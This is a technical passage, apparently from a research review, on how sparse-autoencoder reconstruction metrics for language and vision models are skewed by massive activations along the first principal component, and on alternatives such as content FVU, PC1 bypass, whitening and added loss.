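Delisle and Tan ran each model on five million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, split into passages of at most 128 tokens, and took residual-stream activations from the middle layer. Their TopK SAEs had 64 active features per token and a dictionary four times as wide as the activation vector, or 2,048 features for the smallest model and 32,768 for the largest. On the training text, $w_1$ ranged from 0.70 in Gemma-2-9B to 0.999 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

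The FVU values are from 200,000 tokens of test text for every model except Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three to five SAEs per model. The table lists the models from lowest (best) to highest total FVU.

| Model | $w_1$ on test text | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 0.969 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.967 | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
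| Pythia-1.4B | 0.962 | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.931 | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.955 | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.819 | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.776 | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.693 | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance but leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. Ranking the models by content variance explained instead moves Qwen from first place to last and Pythia-70M from seventh to first. Of the 36 pairs of models, 14 keep their order, including Gemma-2-2B ahead of Gemma-2-9B, and 22 reverse it. A random shuffle would keep 18 on average, so a model's rank by variance explained does not reliably predict its rank by content variance explained.

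Content FVU isn't a clean way to rank models either, because every SAE has 64 active features while the activation vectors range from 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M to 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. As a baseline, Delisle and Tan reconstructed the content from its 64 strongest principal components, which left 34% of the variance unexplained in Pythia-70M and 74% in Pythia-6.9B. The larger model's content is therefore spread over more directions, which makes it harder to reconstruct from either 64 principal components or 64 SAE features.

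Dividing each SAE's content error by this baseline removes most of the trend within the Pythia family. The ratio is about 0.35 in the three smaller models and 0.38 in Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 has the best ratio, 0.26, and Qwen still has the worst, 0.53. A wider spread of content therefore can't explain Qwen's poor result.

### Depth, token choice and passage length

PC1's share of the variance also differs greatly between blocks of the same model. In Pythia-1.4B it is 94% at block 3, 93% at block 12 and 11% at block 23, the last. Three SAEs that each missed 20% of the variance outside PC1 at these blocks would score about 98.8%, 98.6% and 82% on variance explained. A reader would conclude that the last block is much harder to break down into features, even though the three SAEs did equally well outside PC1.

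Pythia-160M has a similar profile. PC1 explains 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3. Its share stays above 87% until layer 8, falls to 45% at layer 10 and rises to 64% at the last layer. In untrained copies of the model, PC1 explains about 4 to 5% at every depth, so its large share in the trained model comes from training.

This rise and fall matches the pattern that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in massive activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 56 attention and feed-forward blocks, the huge values appear at blocks 8 and 10 and disappear at blocks 54 and 55. Comparing two middle layers is therefore safer than comparing a middle layer with an early or late one.

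Delisle and Tan report both total and content FVU at several layers only for publicly released dictionaries. In one set for Gemma-3-1B, total FVU is 12% at layer 13 and 20% at layer 22, but content FVU is 27% at both, so the difference in total FVU does not mean that the layer 13 dictionary reconstructs content better. Most published layer comparisons remain untested because nobody has computed content FVU for them.

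Token choice can matter as much as depth. Dropping the first position of each passage lowers $w_1$ from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 4% in GPT-2. It falls only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen and from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, because these two models also have massive activations at later tokens. An SAE for Llama that misses a quarter of the content variance would score about 99% variance explained on all tokens, but about 76% without the first position.

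Tokenizer settings also have an effect. Llama's tokenizer normally places a start marker before the text. When Delisle and Tan turned this off, dropping the first position lowered $w_1$ only from 98% to 91%. Readers therefore can't tell from "we excluded the first token" alone whether PC1 still dominates.

Passage length affects total FVU because opening tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC1 explained 88% of the variance in 128-token passages, 67% in 512-token passages and 33% in passages of about 2,000 tokens. The total FVU of one released SAE rose from 2.4% to 6.3% to 11.9% over the same three lengths, while its content FVU stayed between 18% and 19%. Someone comparing total FVUs could easily mistake a change in passage length for a change in SAE quality.

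WikiText entries are short, so the values of $w_1$ in the table are probably higher than many SAE projects would find. About one GPT-2 token in 70 had a very large norm in Delisle and Tan's data, and Sun and colleagues found massive activations in GPT-2 only at the opening token. If one token in every 1,024 had such a norm and everything else stayed the same, GPT-2's $w_1$ would fall from 0.97 to roughly 0.7, and its dominance factor would fall from 32 to about 3.

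### Image patches and register tokens

The same thing happens in DINOv2, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. A few patches, mostly in plain background areas, develop very large norms. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) removed these outliers by training models with register tokens, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image.

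Jiang, Dravid and colleagues achieved a similar result without retraining (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, 2025). They identified a small set of neurons that produce the large norms. For each neuron, they copied its highest activation into an added token and set the neuron's activation to zero at every other token. The large norms then moved from the image patches to the added token.

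Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on patch activations from layer 8 of DINOv2-base, with and without registers. The SAEs averaged 32 active features per token.

| Version of DINOv2 | $w_1$ | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.96 | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Added register, 2 neurons redirected | 0.76 | 8.5% | 34.9% |
| Added register, 50 neurons redirected | 0.04 | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Trained with registers | 0.04 | 42.8% | 44.1% |

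The SAE for the model trained with registers has about 33 times the error of the SAE for the standard model by total FVU, but about 1.3 times by content FVU. Redirecting two neurons multiplied total FVU by more than six but hardly changed content FVU. The experiment used only 512 training images and 128 test images, all from one dataset of low-resolution pictures.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) also compared SAEs trained on different sets of DINOv2 tokens. Variance explained was highest, at 0.81, for an SAE trained on register and patch tokens together. The paper suggested that including the registers makes the activations easier for an SAE to model. But register tokens can take over the large norms, so including them may have raised $w_1$ and with it the score. Varma and colleagues divided all activations in a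 set by one number, which leaves $w_1$ unchanged, and they didn't score the variance outside PC1, so whether $w_1$ affected their comparison is untested.

### Training with PC1 removed

Delisle and Tan also changed how they trained the SAE, using a method they call PC1 bypass:

1. Average the training activations and subtract this average, $\mu$, from every activation.
2. Estimate $v_1$ from 50,000 of the centered activations.
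3. Split each centered activation into its PC1 part, $P(x-\mu)$, and the remainder, $Q(x-\mu)$.
4. Train the SAE to rebuild the remainder, with the remainder as its only input.
5. When using the SAE, add the PC1 part and $\mu$ back to its output.

The full reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + P(x-\mu) + \big(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}z + b\big).$$

The SAE no longer has to learn PC1, because each token's PC1 coefficient, a single number, bypasses the SAE and reaches the language model unchanged.

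The next table compares standard and bypass SAEs. The loss columns give the increase in the language model's prediction error, in nats per token, when the SAE's output replaces the original activation.

| Model | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, bypass | Added loss, standard | Added loss, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0% | 21.8% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 14.1% | 13.7% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
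| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 24.3% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.7% | 22.3% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-160M | 14.9% | 14.7% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28.4% | 27.8% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Pythia-70M | 11.3% | 11.2% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.8% | 20.6% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Both measures improve in all nine models, but by far the most in Qwen, where content error falls by 33.9% and added loss by 43.8%. In the other eight, content error falls by 0.8 to 4.9% and added loss by 0.6 to 10.6%.

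The standard SAEs wasted much of their capacity on PC1. At tokens with very large norms, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen pointed partly along PC1. At ordinary tokens, about 3 did in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 did in Qwen, which probably explains why the bypass helped Qwen so much more. It reduced Qwen's content error relative to the principal-component baseline from 0.53 to 0.36, in line with the Pythia models. Qwen therefore ranked last on content FVU partly because of how the standard SAE handled PC1.

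Bypass has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it uses 64 features plus the PC1 coefficient. To match the total of 64 numbers per token, Delisle and Tan retrained it with 63 features. It kept 99% of the improvement in content error in Qwen, 80% in Pythia-1.4B, 75% in GPT-2 and 68% in Gemma-2-2B. In DINOv2, they also tried bypassing a random direction. This gave a content FVU of 34.4%, compared with 34.3% for the standard SAE and 33.3% for PC1 bypass, so the improvement evidently doesn't come from the extra number alone.

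Better reconstruction did not make the features more useful for classifying text. In each of eight models, the average accuracy of classifiers that used 20 SAE features differed by at most one percentage point between the two kinds of SAE.

### Whether a score can leave PC1 out

One objection to content FVU is that it ignores a direction the model depends on. Delisle and Tan tested this by replacing every token's PC1 coefficient with the average. The loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.00 to 3.19 in Gemma-2-2B. Doing the same to a random direction never raised the loss by more than 0.013. Vision models also rely on their outliers. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons responsible for them in OpenCLIP, another vision transformer, without moving the neurons' output elsewhere, accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell by about 20%.

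The models need PC1, but in several of them its coefficient carries little information about the particular text. Delisle and Tan next replaced each coefficient with the average for that position in the passage, regardless of the words there. The loss stayed within 0.004 of normal in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and both Gemma models. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' earlier finding that massive activations can be set to their averages without harm. In Qwen, however, the loss still rose to 4.44, and in Pythia-6.9B it rose from 2.97 to 3.27. These models have massive activations at later tokens whose positions vary, so a coefficient chosen by position alone is often wrong.

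PC1 was also of little use for classifying text. Removing it from the full activations changed probe accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in every model. Probes on PC1 alone were 38 to 40% accurate, which was worse than probes on 20 randomly chosen SAE features. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, PC1 explained 32% of the variation in how surprising the next token was, while all the other directions together explained 19%.

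Removing PC1 from the score is also milder than removing the outlier tokens, because it discards only one direction and keeps the rest of the information in those tokens. This matters in vision models, where outlier tokens can carry useful information. Jiang and colleagues identified the subject of an image with 84.5% accuracy from a single outlier token in DINOv2, compared with 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the image.

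Content FVU is incomplete because a dictionary that replaced PC1 with its average could have a perfect content score and still ruin Qwen's predictions. Its total FVU, however, would be almost 100%. If a paper reports both scores and $w_1$, readers can use the decomposition to calculate the error along PC1.

The added loss is a more direct check because it weights errors in every direction by their effect on the model. Total FVU puts 18 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as added loss, which is what chance would give, and content FVU does so for 20. Removing PC1 corrects the reconstruction score, but neither version of FVU reliably shows which model's loss rises least when an SAE replaces its activations.

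### Comparisons within one layer

Variance explained is much safer for comparing SAEs trained on the same activations. The dominance factor is then the same for all of them, so total and content FVU agree on the order as long as each SAE rebuilds PC1 well. Delisle and Tan varied the dictionary width and the number of active features in GPT-2:

| GPT-2 SAE | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
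| 128 active features | 0.51% | 11.3% |
| Double width | 0.59% | 13.1% |
| Standard (64 active, width $4d$) | 0.68% | 14.9% |
| Half width | 0.80% | 17.6% |
| 32 active features | 0.83% | 18.3% |

Both scores give the same order, and the ratio between them is 22 in every row, so these comparisons are valid. They can become invalid if the SAEs reconstruct PC1 with different accuracy, as happens after whitening, when content error falls and total error rises.

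The experiments used small dictionaries. A wider dictionary would lower both scores without closing the gap between them, but it might reduce the benefit of bypass. In GPT-2, doubling the width lowered content error by 12%, compared with 3% for bypass. No one has measured the gain from bypass in very wide dictionaries. For the values of $w_1$, using a single corpus is a bigger limitation than using small dictionaries, because these values depend on how often massive activations occur in the text.

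Two SAEs can explain the same share of the variance in the same activations and still differ in how well their individual features predict labels. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 features on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. One was a standard SAE, and another chose its active features mostly by direction, with much less weight on the activation norm. Both explained 77% of the variance, but the single feature that best predicted a given label had an average accuracy of 67% in the standard SAE and 81% in the other.

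On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the standard SAE's variance explained was −184, because its reconstructions were on average 9.5 times as long as the originals. The other SAE scored 0.33 on the same tokens. An error that large on a quarter of the tokens would bring any overall average far below zero, so the 77% must come from different tokens or a different calculation.

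## Released dictionaries scored under different normalization conventions

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set for the Gemma 2 models, used more than a fifth as much as training GPT-3. Many researchers therefore download a released set and rely on its published reconstruction scores. Comparing these scores across sets is risky because the developers rescaled the activations differently and left out different tokens.

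### What each release does to the activations

OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 change the activations most. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) subtract each vector's mean from its coordinates and then divide the vector by its length. They do this before encoding and compute the error on the normalized vectors, so a token with a huge norm counts no more in the score than any other.

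*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) multiplies all activations at one location in the model by the same factor, so that their mean squared norm is 1. It folds this factor into the SAE's weights after training, so users can feed in raw activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the Gemma 3 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) also uses a single factor, but one that makes the average norm $\sqrt{d}$.

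*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, instead drops activations with extremely large norms from training. It gives no cutoff but reports that these outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. The description of the Pythia SAE comes from Delisle and Tan, who mention only that it subtracts a learned bias.

| Release | Scaling | Subtracted before encoding | Left out of training |
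|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-2 | every token to length 1 | the vector's own average coordinate, then a learned bias | nothing stated |
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | one factor per location | a learned bias | start, end and padding tokens |
| Llama Scope | one factor per location | nothing | start and end tokens |
| Pythia-160M | none reported | a learned bias | nothing reported |
| Qwen-Scope | none stated | nothing stated | activations with extreme norms |

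Multiplying all activations by one factor leaves FVU unchanged, so the difference between Gemma Scope's scaling and Llama Scope's is harmless for scoring. Per-token normalization does affect FVU. Suppose one token in 128 has a vector 30 times as long as the others, and the mean is zero. An SAE misses 1% of the long vector's squared length and 20% of everyone else's. On raw activations its FVU is

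$$\frac{900\times 0.01 + 127\times 0.2}{900+127} \approx 3.3\%,$$

while on normalized activations it is

$$\frac{0.01 + 127\times 0.2}{128} \approx 19.9\%.$$

The relative error on each token is the same in both cases.

The denominators differ too. Gao and colleagues and both Gemma Scope papers divide by the error of always predicting the mean, which gives the usual FVU. The formula for "explained variance" in Llama Scope divides by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean. Since $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 = V + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$, where $V$ is the total variance, averaging the numerator and the denominator separately gives

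$$1-\mathrm{EV} = \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1+\lVert\mu\rVert^2/V}.$$

If the mean activation is as large as the typical variation between tokens, an SAE with an FVU of 20% has an explained variance of 90% instead of 80% when total variance is computed without subtracting the mean. An SAE that always output the mean would score 50% this way instead of the usual 0%.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) trains one SAE on activations from several layers and divides each token's squared error by that token's squared norm, so that layers with long vectors don't dominate the training loss. That makes sense for training, but the resulting number isn't an FVU as defined in the other releases.

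### The same dictionaries rescored

Delisle and Tan scored 51 released SAEs on Wikipedia text and computed total and content FVU for each. They used 128-token passages for all but the Pythia SAE, kept OpenAI's normalization, and left out special tokens where the release had done so. The ratio of content FVU to total FVU shows how far total FVU understates the error outside PC1.

| Release | SAEs scored | Median content ÷ total | Range |
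|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 6 | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI GPT-2 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | 24 | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 1.49 | – |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma-3-1B) | 12 | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 6 | 98.8 | 4.0–220 |
| Qwen-Scope, extreme norms removed | 6 | 1.03 | 1.03–1.09 |

The total FVUs of Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs are therefore close to their content FVUs, though for OpenAI's this depends on the normalization. For one GPT-2 dictionary, Delisle and Tan found that the ratio between the two FVUs was 1.03 on normalized activations but 10.9 on raw ones.

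Comparing scores from different sources can be badly misleading. OpenAI's narrower GPT-2 SAE and the one that Delisle and Tan trained on raw GPT-2 activations both have 32 active features. OpenAI's has a total FVU of 17.7% on normalized activations, while Delisle and Tan's has a total FVU of 0.83%, about a twentieth as much. Their content FVUs are 18.2% and 18.3% respectively, so the gap in total FVU doesn't mean that one SAE is twenty times better. The near tie in content FVU is partly luck, since the two SAEs come from different layers and OpenAI's is more than ten times as wide.

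Comparing Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 by total FVU is also misleading. A Llama Scope dictionary with 32 active features at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B has a total FVU of 37.1%, while a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with about 21 active features at layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B has a total FVU of 16.6%. Their content FVUs are much closer, at 37.8% and 36.2%.

Excluding special tokens reduces the problem in the Gemma models but doesn't remove it. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, excluding all special tokens lowers PC1's share of the variance from 77% to 15%. Excluding only the first position of each sequence lowers it to 67%, probably because padding can push the start marker to a later position. The code therefore has to identify the marker by its token rather than its position.

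Gemma Scope's median of 1.05 also hides differences between layers. These are its dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B with about 16,000 features and similar L0:

| Layer of Gemma-2-9B | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 114 | 22.8% | 23.6% |
| 21 | 127 | 18.1% | 28.2% |
| 35 | 122 | 25.1% | 26.3% |

Layer 21 has the lowest total FVU and the highest content FVU, even though its SAE has slightly more active features than the other two. Anyone using total FVU to find the best-reconstructed layer would pick the one with the worst reconstruction outside PC1.

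The Pythia figure isn't comparable with the rest because it comes from passages of 2,049 tokens. At 128 tokens, the length used for the other releases, the same SAE's ratio is 8.07.

### Removing tokens by their norm

Since Qwen-Scope gives no cutoff, Delisle and Tan tried removing tokens whose norms exceeded 5, 10 or 20 times the median. The next table shows results for the Qwen3-8B SAEs with 50 active features, with and without the cutoff of 5 times the median.

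| Layer | Tokens | $w_1$ | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | all | 99.7% | 102% | 17,843% |
| 7 | filtered | 2.9% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| 18 | all | 99.1% | 22.5% | 2,077% |
| 18 | filtered | 2.5% | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| 30 | all | 75.0% | 7.4% | 29.5% |
| 30 | filtered | 7.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% |

The filter removed about 0.8% of tokens, or roughly one per 128-token passage. This fits *Qwen-Scope*'s remark that most outliers are first tokens.

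At layer 7, the unfiltered score is worse than always predicting the mean. The SAE was not trained on such tokens and reconstructs them badly. When its error is decomposed along PC1, about half lies outside PC1, where the ordinary tokens have very little variance, so content FVU is very large. Dividing total FVU by $1-w_1$ would give about 35,000%, twice the measured content FVU, because that shortcut works only for SAEs that reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly.

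At layer 18, total FVU misleads in the opposite direction. Filtering raises it from 22.5% to 32.9%, which makes the SAE look worse, while content FVU falls from 2,077% to 33.7%. The long vectors accounted for most of the error, but for an even larger share of the variance in the denominator.

The choice of threshold matters at layer 30. A threshold of 5 or 10 times the median removes the outliers, but a threshold of 20 times removes none and leaves the ratio at 4.0. At layers 7 and 18, all three thresholds gave identical results. Ordinary vectors are longer in late layers, so a threshold set relative to the median can remove the outliers at one depth and leave them in at another. Two papers with results described as excluding outliers may therefore have scored different tokens.

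Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs on filtered activations, with a cutoff of ten times the median. On tokens below the cutoff, content FVU was slightly lower than for standard SAEs in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and higher in Qwen-2.5-7B (34.3% against 27.8%). The filtered SAEs failed when the evaluation included all tokens. GPT-2's total FVU rose from 0.43% to 353%, and the model's loss with the SAE in place rose from 4.11 to 5.32. Anyone using a filtered dictionary should probably leave the activations of extreme tokens unchanged when inserting reconstructions into the model.

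Filtering doesn't always remove PC1's dominance either. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the standard SAE's content FVU on tokens below the cutoff was still about 20 times its total FVU, which implies that PC1 accounted for about 95% of the remaining variance.

### How scaling affects the features an SAE learns

The choice of scaling also affects training. Gemma Scope's SAEs minimise the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active features. The squared error grows with the activations but this penalty doesn't, so the mismatch is larger than the one described earlier for ReLU SAEs. Without rescaling, a layer with longer vectors ends up with more active features under the same $\lambda$.

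Lieberum and colleagues scale activations because raw norms can vary by several orders of magnitude between locations. With ReLU SAEs, using the same sparsity penalty for all layers of GPT-2 can produce an L0 of around 10 in some layers and around 100 in others. More active features usually mean better reconstruction, so differences in variance explained between these layers mostly reflect differences in L0.

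A single factor per layer corrects for differences between layers, but not between tokens. A standard SAE scores feature $i$ on an activation by the inner product

$$w_i\cdot x = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos(w_i,x),$$

so a long vector raises the scores of all the features it partly aligns with. This matters most with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number per token. If $w_i$ has length 1, a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 scores 2, while a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores only 0.9. The long vector gets the slot despite the poorer match.

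Naihin and Stambler propose a score that learns how much the norm should count. Their paper was a spotlight at an ICML 2026 workshop. With $w_i$ at length 1 and the SAE's decoder bias subtracted from $x$, the score is

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x,w_i) + b_i.$$

Setting the exponent $a=1$ gives the ordinary inner product, up to a constant factor, and $a=0$ uses direction alone. In Qwen3-8B, training gave $a\approx0.26$, so a vector ten times as long scores only 1.8 times as high. When each feature had its own exponent, none exceeded 0.5.

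This SAE, also discussed at the end of the previous section, has single features that predict labels better than the standard SAE's. To explain the gap, Naihin and Stambler matched features between the two SAEs and found 8,661 matches. On those features alone, the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 2. The standard SAE's other 55,789 features, most of its dictionary, had no match, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms.

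The new score also helped under ordinary TopK, where every token has its own slots, so competition between tokens isn't the only cause. The gain there was only 5 to 7 points, though. Giving short and long vectors equal influence on the training gradients closed at most 6.8% of the gap. Swapping directions between random pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms, so the model depends far more on direction than on norm.

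The new score's advantage was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in deep layers of three models with LayerNorm. The standard SAE was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment. About 20% of the features in each kind of SAE passed an automated interpretability test, so the features that respond to long vectors may encode something that the labelled tasks don't measure.

The standard SAE scores well overall but has a hugely negative score on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. Naihin and Stambler explain that they divide by the variance within that quarter, which they say is small compared with the overall variance. This can't fully explain the discrepancy, because the errors on those tokens could be small relative to the overall variance only if a few gigantic vectors supplied most of that variance. Those vectors would be in the same quarter and would make its variance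 large too.

Normalizing every token before encoding is a cruder way to remove the norm, and it doesn't reliably help. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with normalization like OpenAI's and reversed it before scoring. Content FVU was 13.8% in GPT-2, compared with 13.7% for the standard SAE, and 47.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 32.3%. OpenAI's convention makes total FVU more informative, but these results give no reason to expect it to improve reconstruction.

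### Whitening before training and before scoring

Whitening rescales directions instead of tokens. The decomposition of FVU along PC1 extends to all $d$ principal directions. If direction $j$ holds a share $w_j$ of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{raw}}=\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,\mathrm{FVU}_j, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{whitened}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{FVU}_j.$$

If PC1 holds a share $w_1=0.97$ of the variance in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, an SAE that reconstructs only PC1, and does so exactly, has an FVU of 3% on raw activations and 99.9% on whitened ones. However, the whitened score gives a direction of pure noise as much weight as PC1.

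Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on whitened activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Their SAEs encode and decode the whitened activations, then undo the whitening before computing the error. The error therefore still weights high-variance directions most, but the encoder receives every direction at the same scale.

Whitening lowered the variance explained by TopK SAEs from 84% to 79% but raised the average accuracy of the best single feature on labelled tasks from 75% to 81%. ReLU SAEs changed by similar amounts. Ranking the SAEs by variance explained would therefore favour the ones whose individual features predict labels less accurately.

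Sarawatula and Klindt also report much larger gains on two tests that switch off features and check whether only the intended concept is affected. In ReLU SAEs, whitening raised one of these scores by 372%, but from a very low base (0.021 to 0.098). TopK SAEs scored 0.141 on the same test without whitening, and whitening did not significantly change their score on either test.

Delisle and Tan tested whitening on four models and measured both kinds of FVU after undoing the whitening. The last column is the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activations.

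| Model | Total FVU, standard → whitened | Content FVU, standard → whitened | Loss, standard → whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.040% → 0.096% | 32.3% → 19.6% | 2.505 → 2.465 |
| GPT-2 | 0.43% → 0.49% | 13.7% → 13.4% | 4.114 → 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% → 0.95% | 22.1% → 21.8% | 3.196 → 3.202 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.40% → 4.91% | 19.8% → 20.0% | 3.042 → 3.041 |

In Qwen, whitening lowers content error by 39% but multiplies total error by 2.4. About three quarters of the whitened SAE's error lies along PC1, which the standard SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. The model's loss still improves with whitening, so total FVU ranks the two SAEs in the wrong order. PC1 bypass lowers content error by 38% with the same number of coefficients, and it also lowers total error. In the other three models, whitening changes content error very little.

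### Loss recovered

Some researchers avoid reconstruction scores and measure how well the language model predicts text with the SAE inserted. Many report the result as *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace them. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that gives the same loss as zeros scores 0%.

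Loss recovered makes even a poor SAE look good because its baseline sets the whole residual stream to zero. This erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ is very high. If zeroing adds 10 nats to the loss, an SAE that adds half a nat still scores 95%.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE, with 16 million features, into GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. They preferred this compute equivalent as a measure. It is more meaningful than the percentage of loss recovered, but calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that family of models, which outsiders usually don't know for commercial models.

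For a fixed model and layer, the added loss is proportional to the share not recovered, so small differences near 100% can matter. Sarawatula and Klindt report that whitening lowered a score of this kind from 0.990 to 0.968 in TopK SAEs, which they describe as a 2.3% decrease. But the share not recovered rose from 1.0% to 3.2%, so the added loss roughly tripled.

Loss recovered is also hard to compare between layers, because $L_{\text{zero}}$ can differ from layer to layer. Suppose an SAE adds 0.2 nats to the loss at each of two layers. If zeroing the activations adds 4 nats at the first layer and 10 at the second, loss recovered is 95% at the first and 98% at the second.

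Massive activations are a plausible source of such differences. Sun and colleagues set only the massive activations to zero, in the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-13B, this changed two values per text and raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, an increase in loss of about 7 nats. Setting the same values to their averages did no harm in either LLaMA2-13B or LLaMA2-7B. A zero baseline therefore removes nearly constant values that the model needs, and restoring them raises an SAE's score.

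In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so zeroing removes them at most layers but not at the earliest ones. We infer that this distorts comparisons of loss recovered between layers. Sun and colleagues changed only the massive activations, so their experiment can't show how much losing them adds to the damage when the rest of the residual stream is also zeroed. Replacing activations with their mean at each position, instead of with zeros, would keep most of the constant part in models whose massive activations occur only at the first token.

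Lieberum and colleagues avoid the baseline by using the added loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}-L_{\text{original}}$, as their main measure. The added loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on attention or feed-forward outputs, although FVU was roughly the same. They suggest this is because each block adds only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in one block's output changes the stream very little. Dividing by the zero baseline could hide this difference, since zeroing the whole stream raises the loss far more than zeroing one block's output.

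## Which features count as important across training runs

Researchers also use loss to rank the features inside a single SAE. They set each feature to zero, one at a time, and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. The features whose removal worsens prediction the most count as the most important. Researchers use the top features to trace circuits, the chains of features behind a particular behaviour, or to find features that a classifier relies on by mistake. If a second training run produces different top features, the ranking depends on the run as well as the model.

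Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors. For a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run, even with nine runs to search. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single run misses features that people could interpret.

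One would expect important features to recur more often across training runs, because the model and the data should constrain them more. Frequently active features do recur more often. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched features across runs on Pythia-160M and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent.

Delisle and Tan found, by contrast, that the most important features are less likely to be shared between runs. They call a feature shared if any decoder direction in the other run has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. In the five models with the strongest effect (GPT-2, Qwen and the three larger Pythias), they report that 5–11% of the 50 most important features were shared, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. The table uses their fullest ranking, which covers every feature in use and gives 4–13% for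 the most important features in the same models.

| Model | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0% | 6.0% | 39.0% | 62.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-2 | 10.0% | 5.5% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 46.6% |
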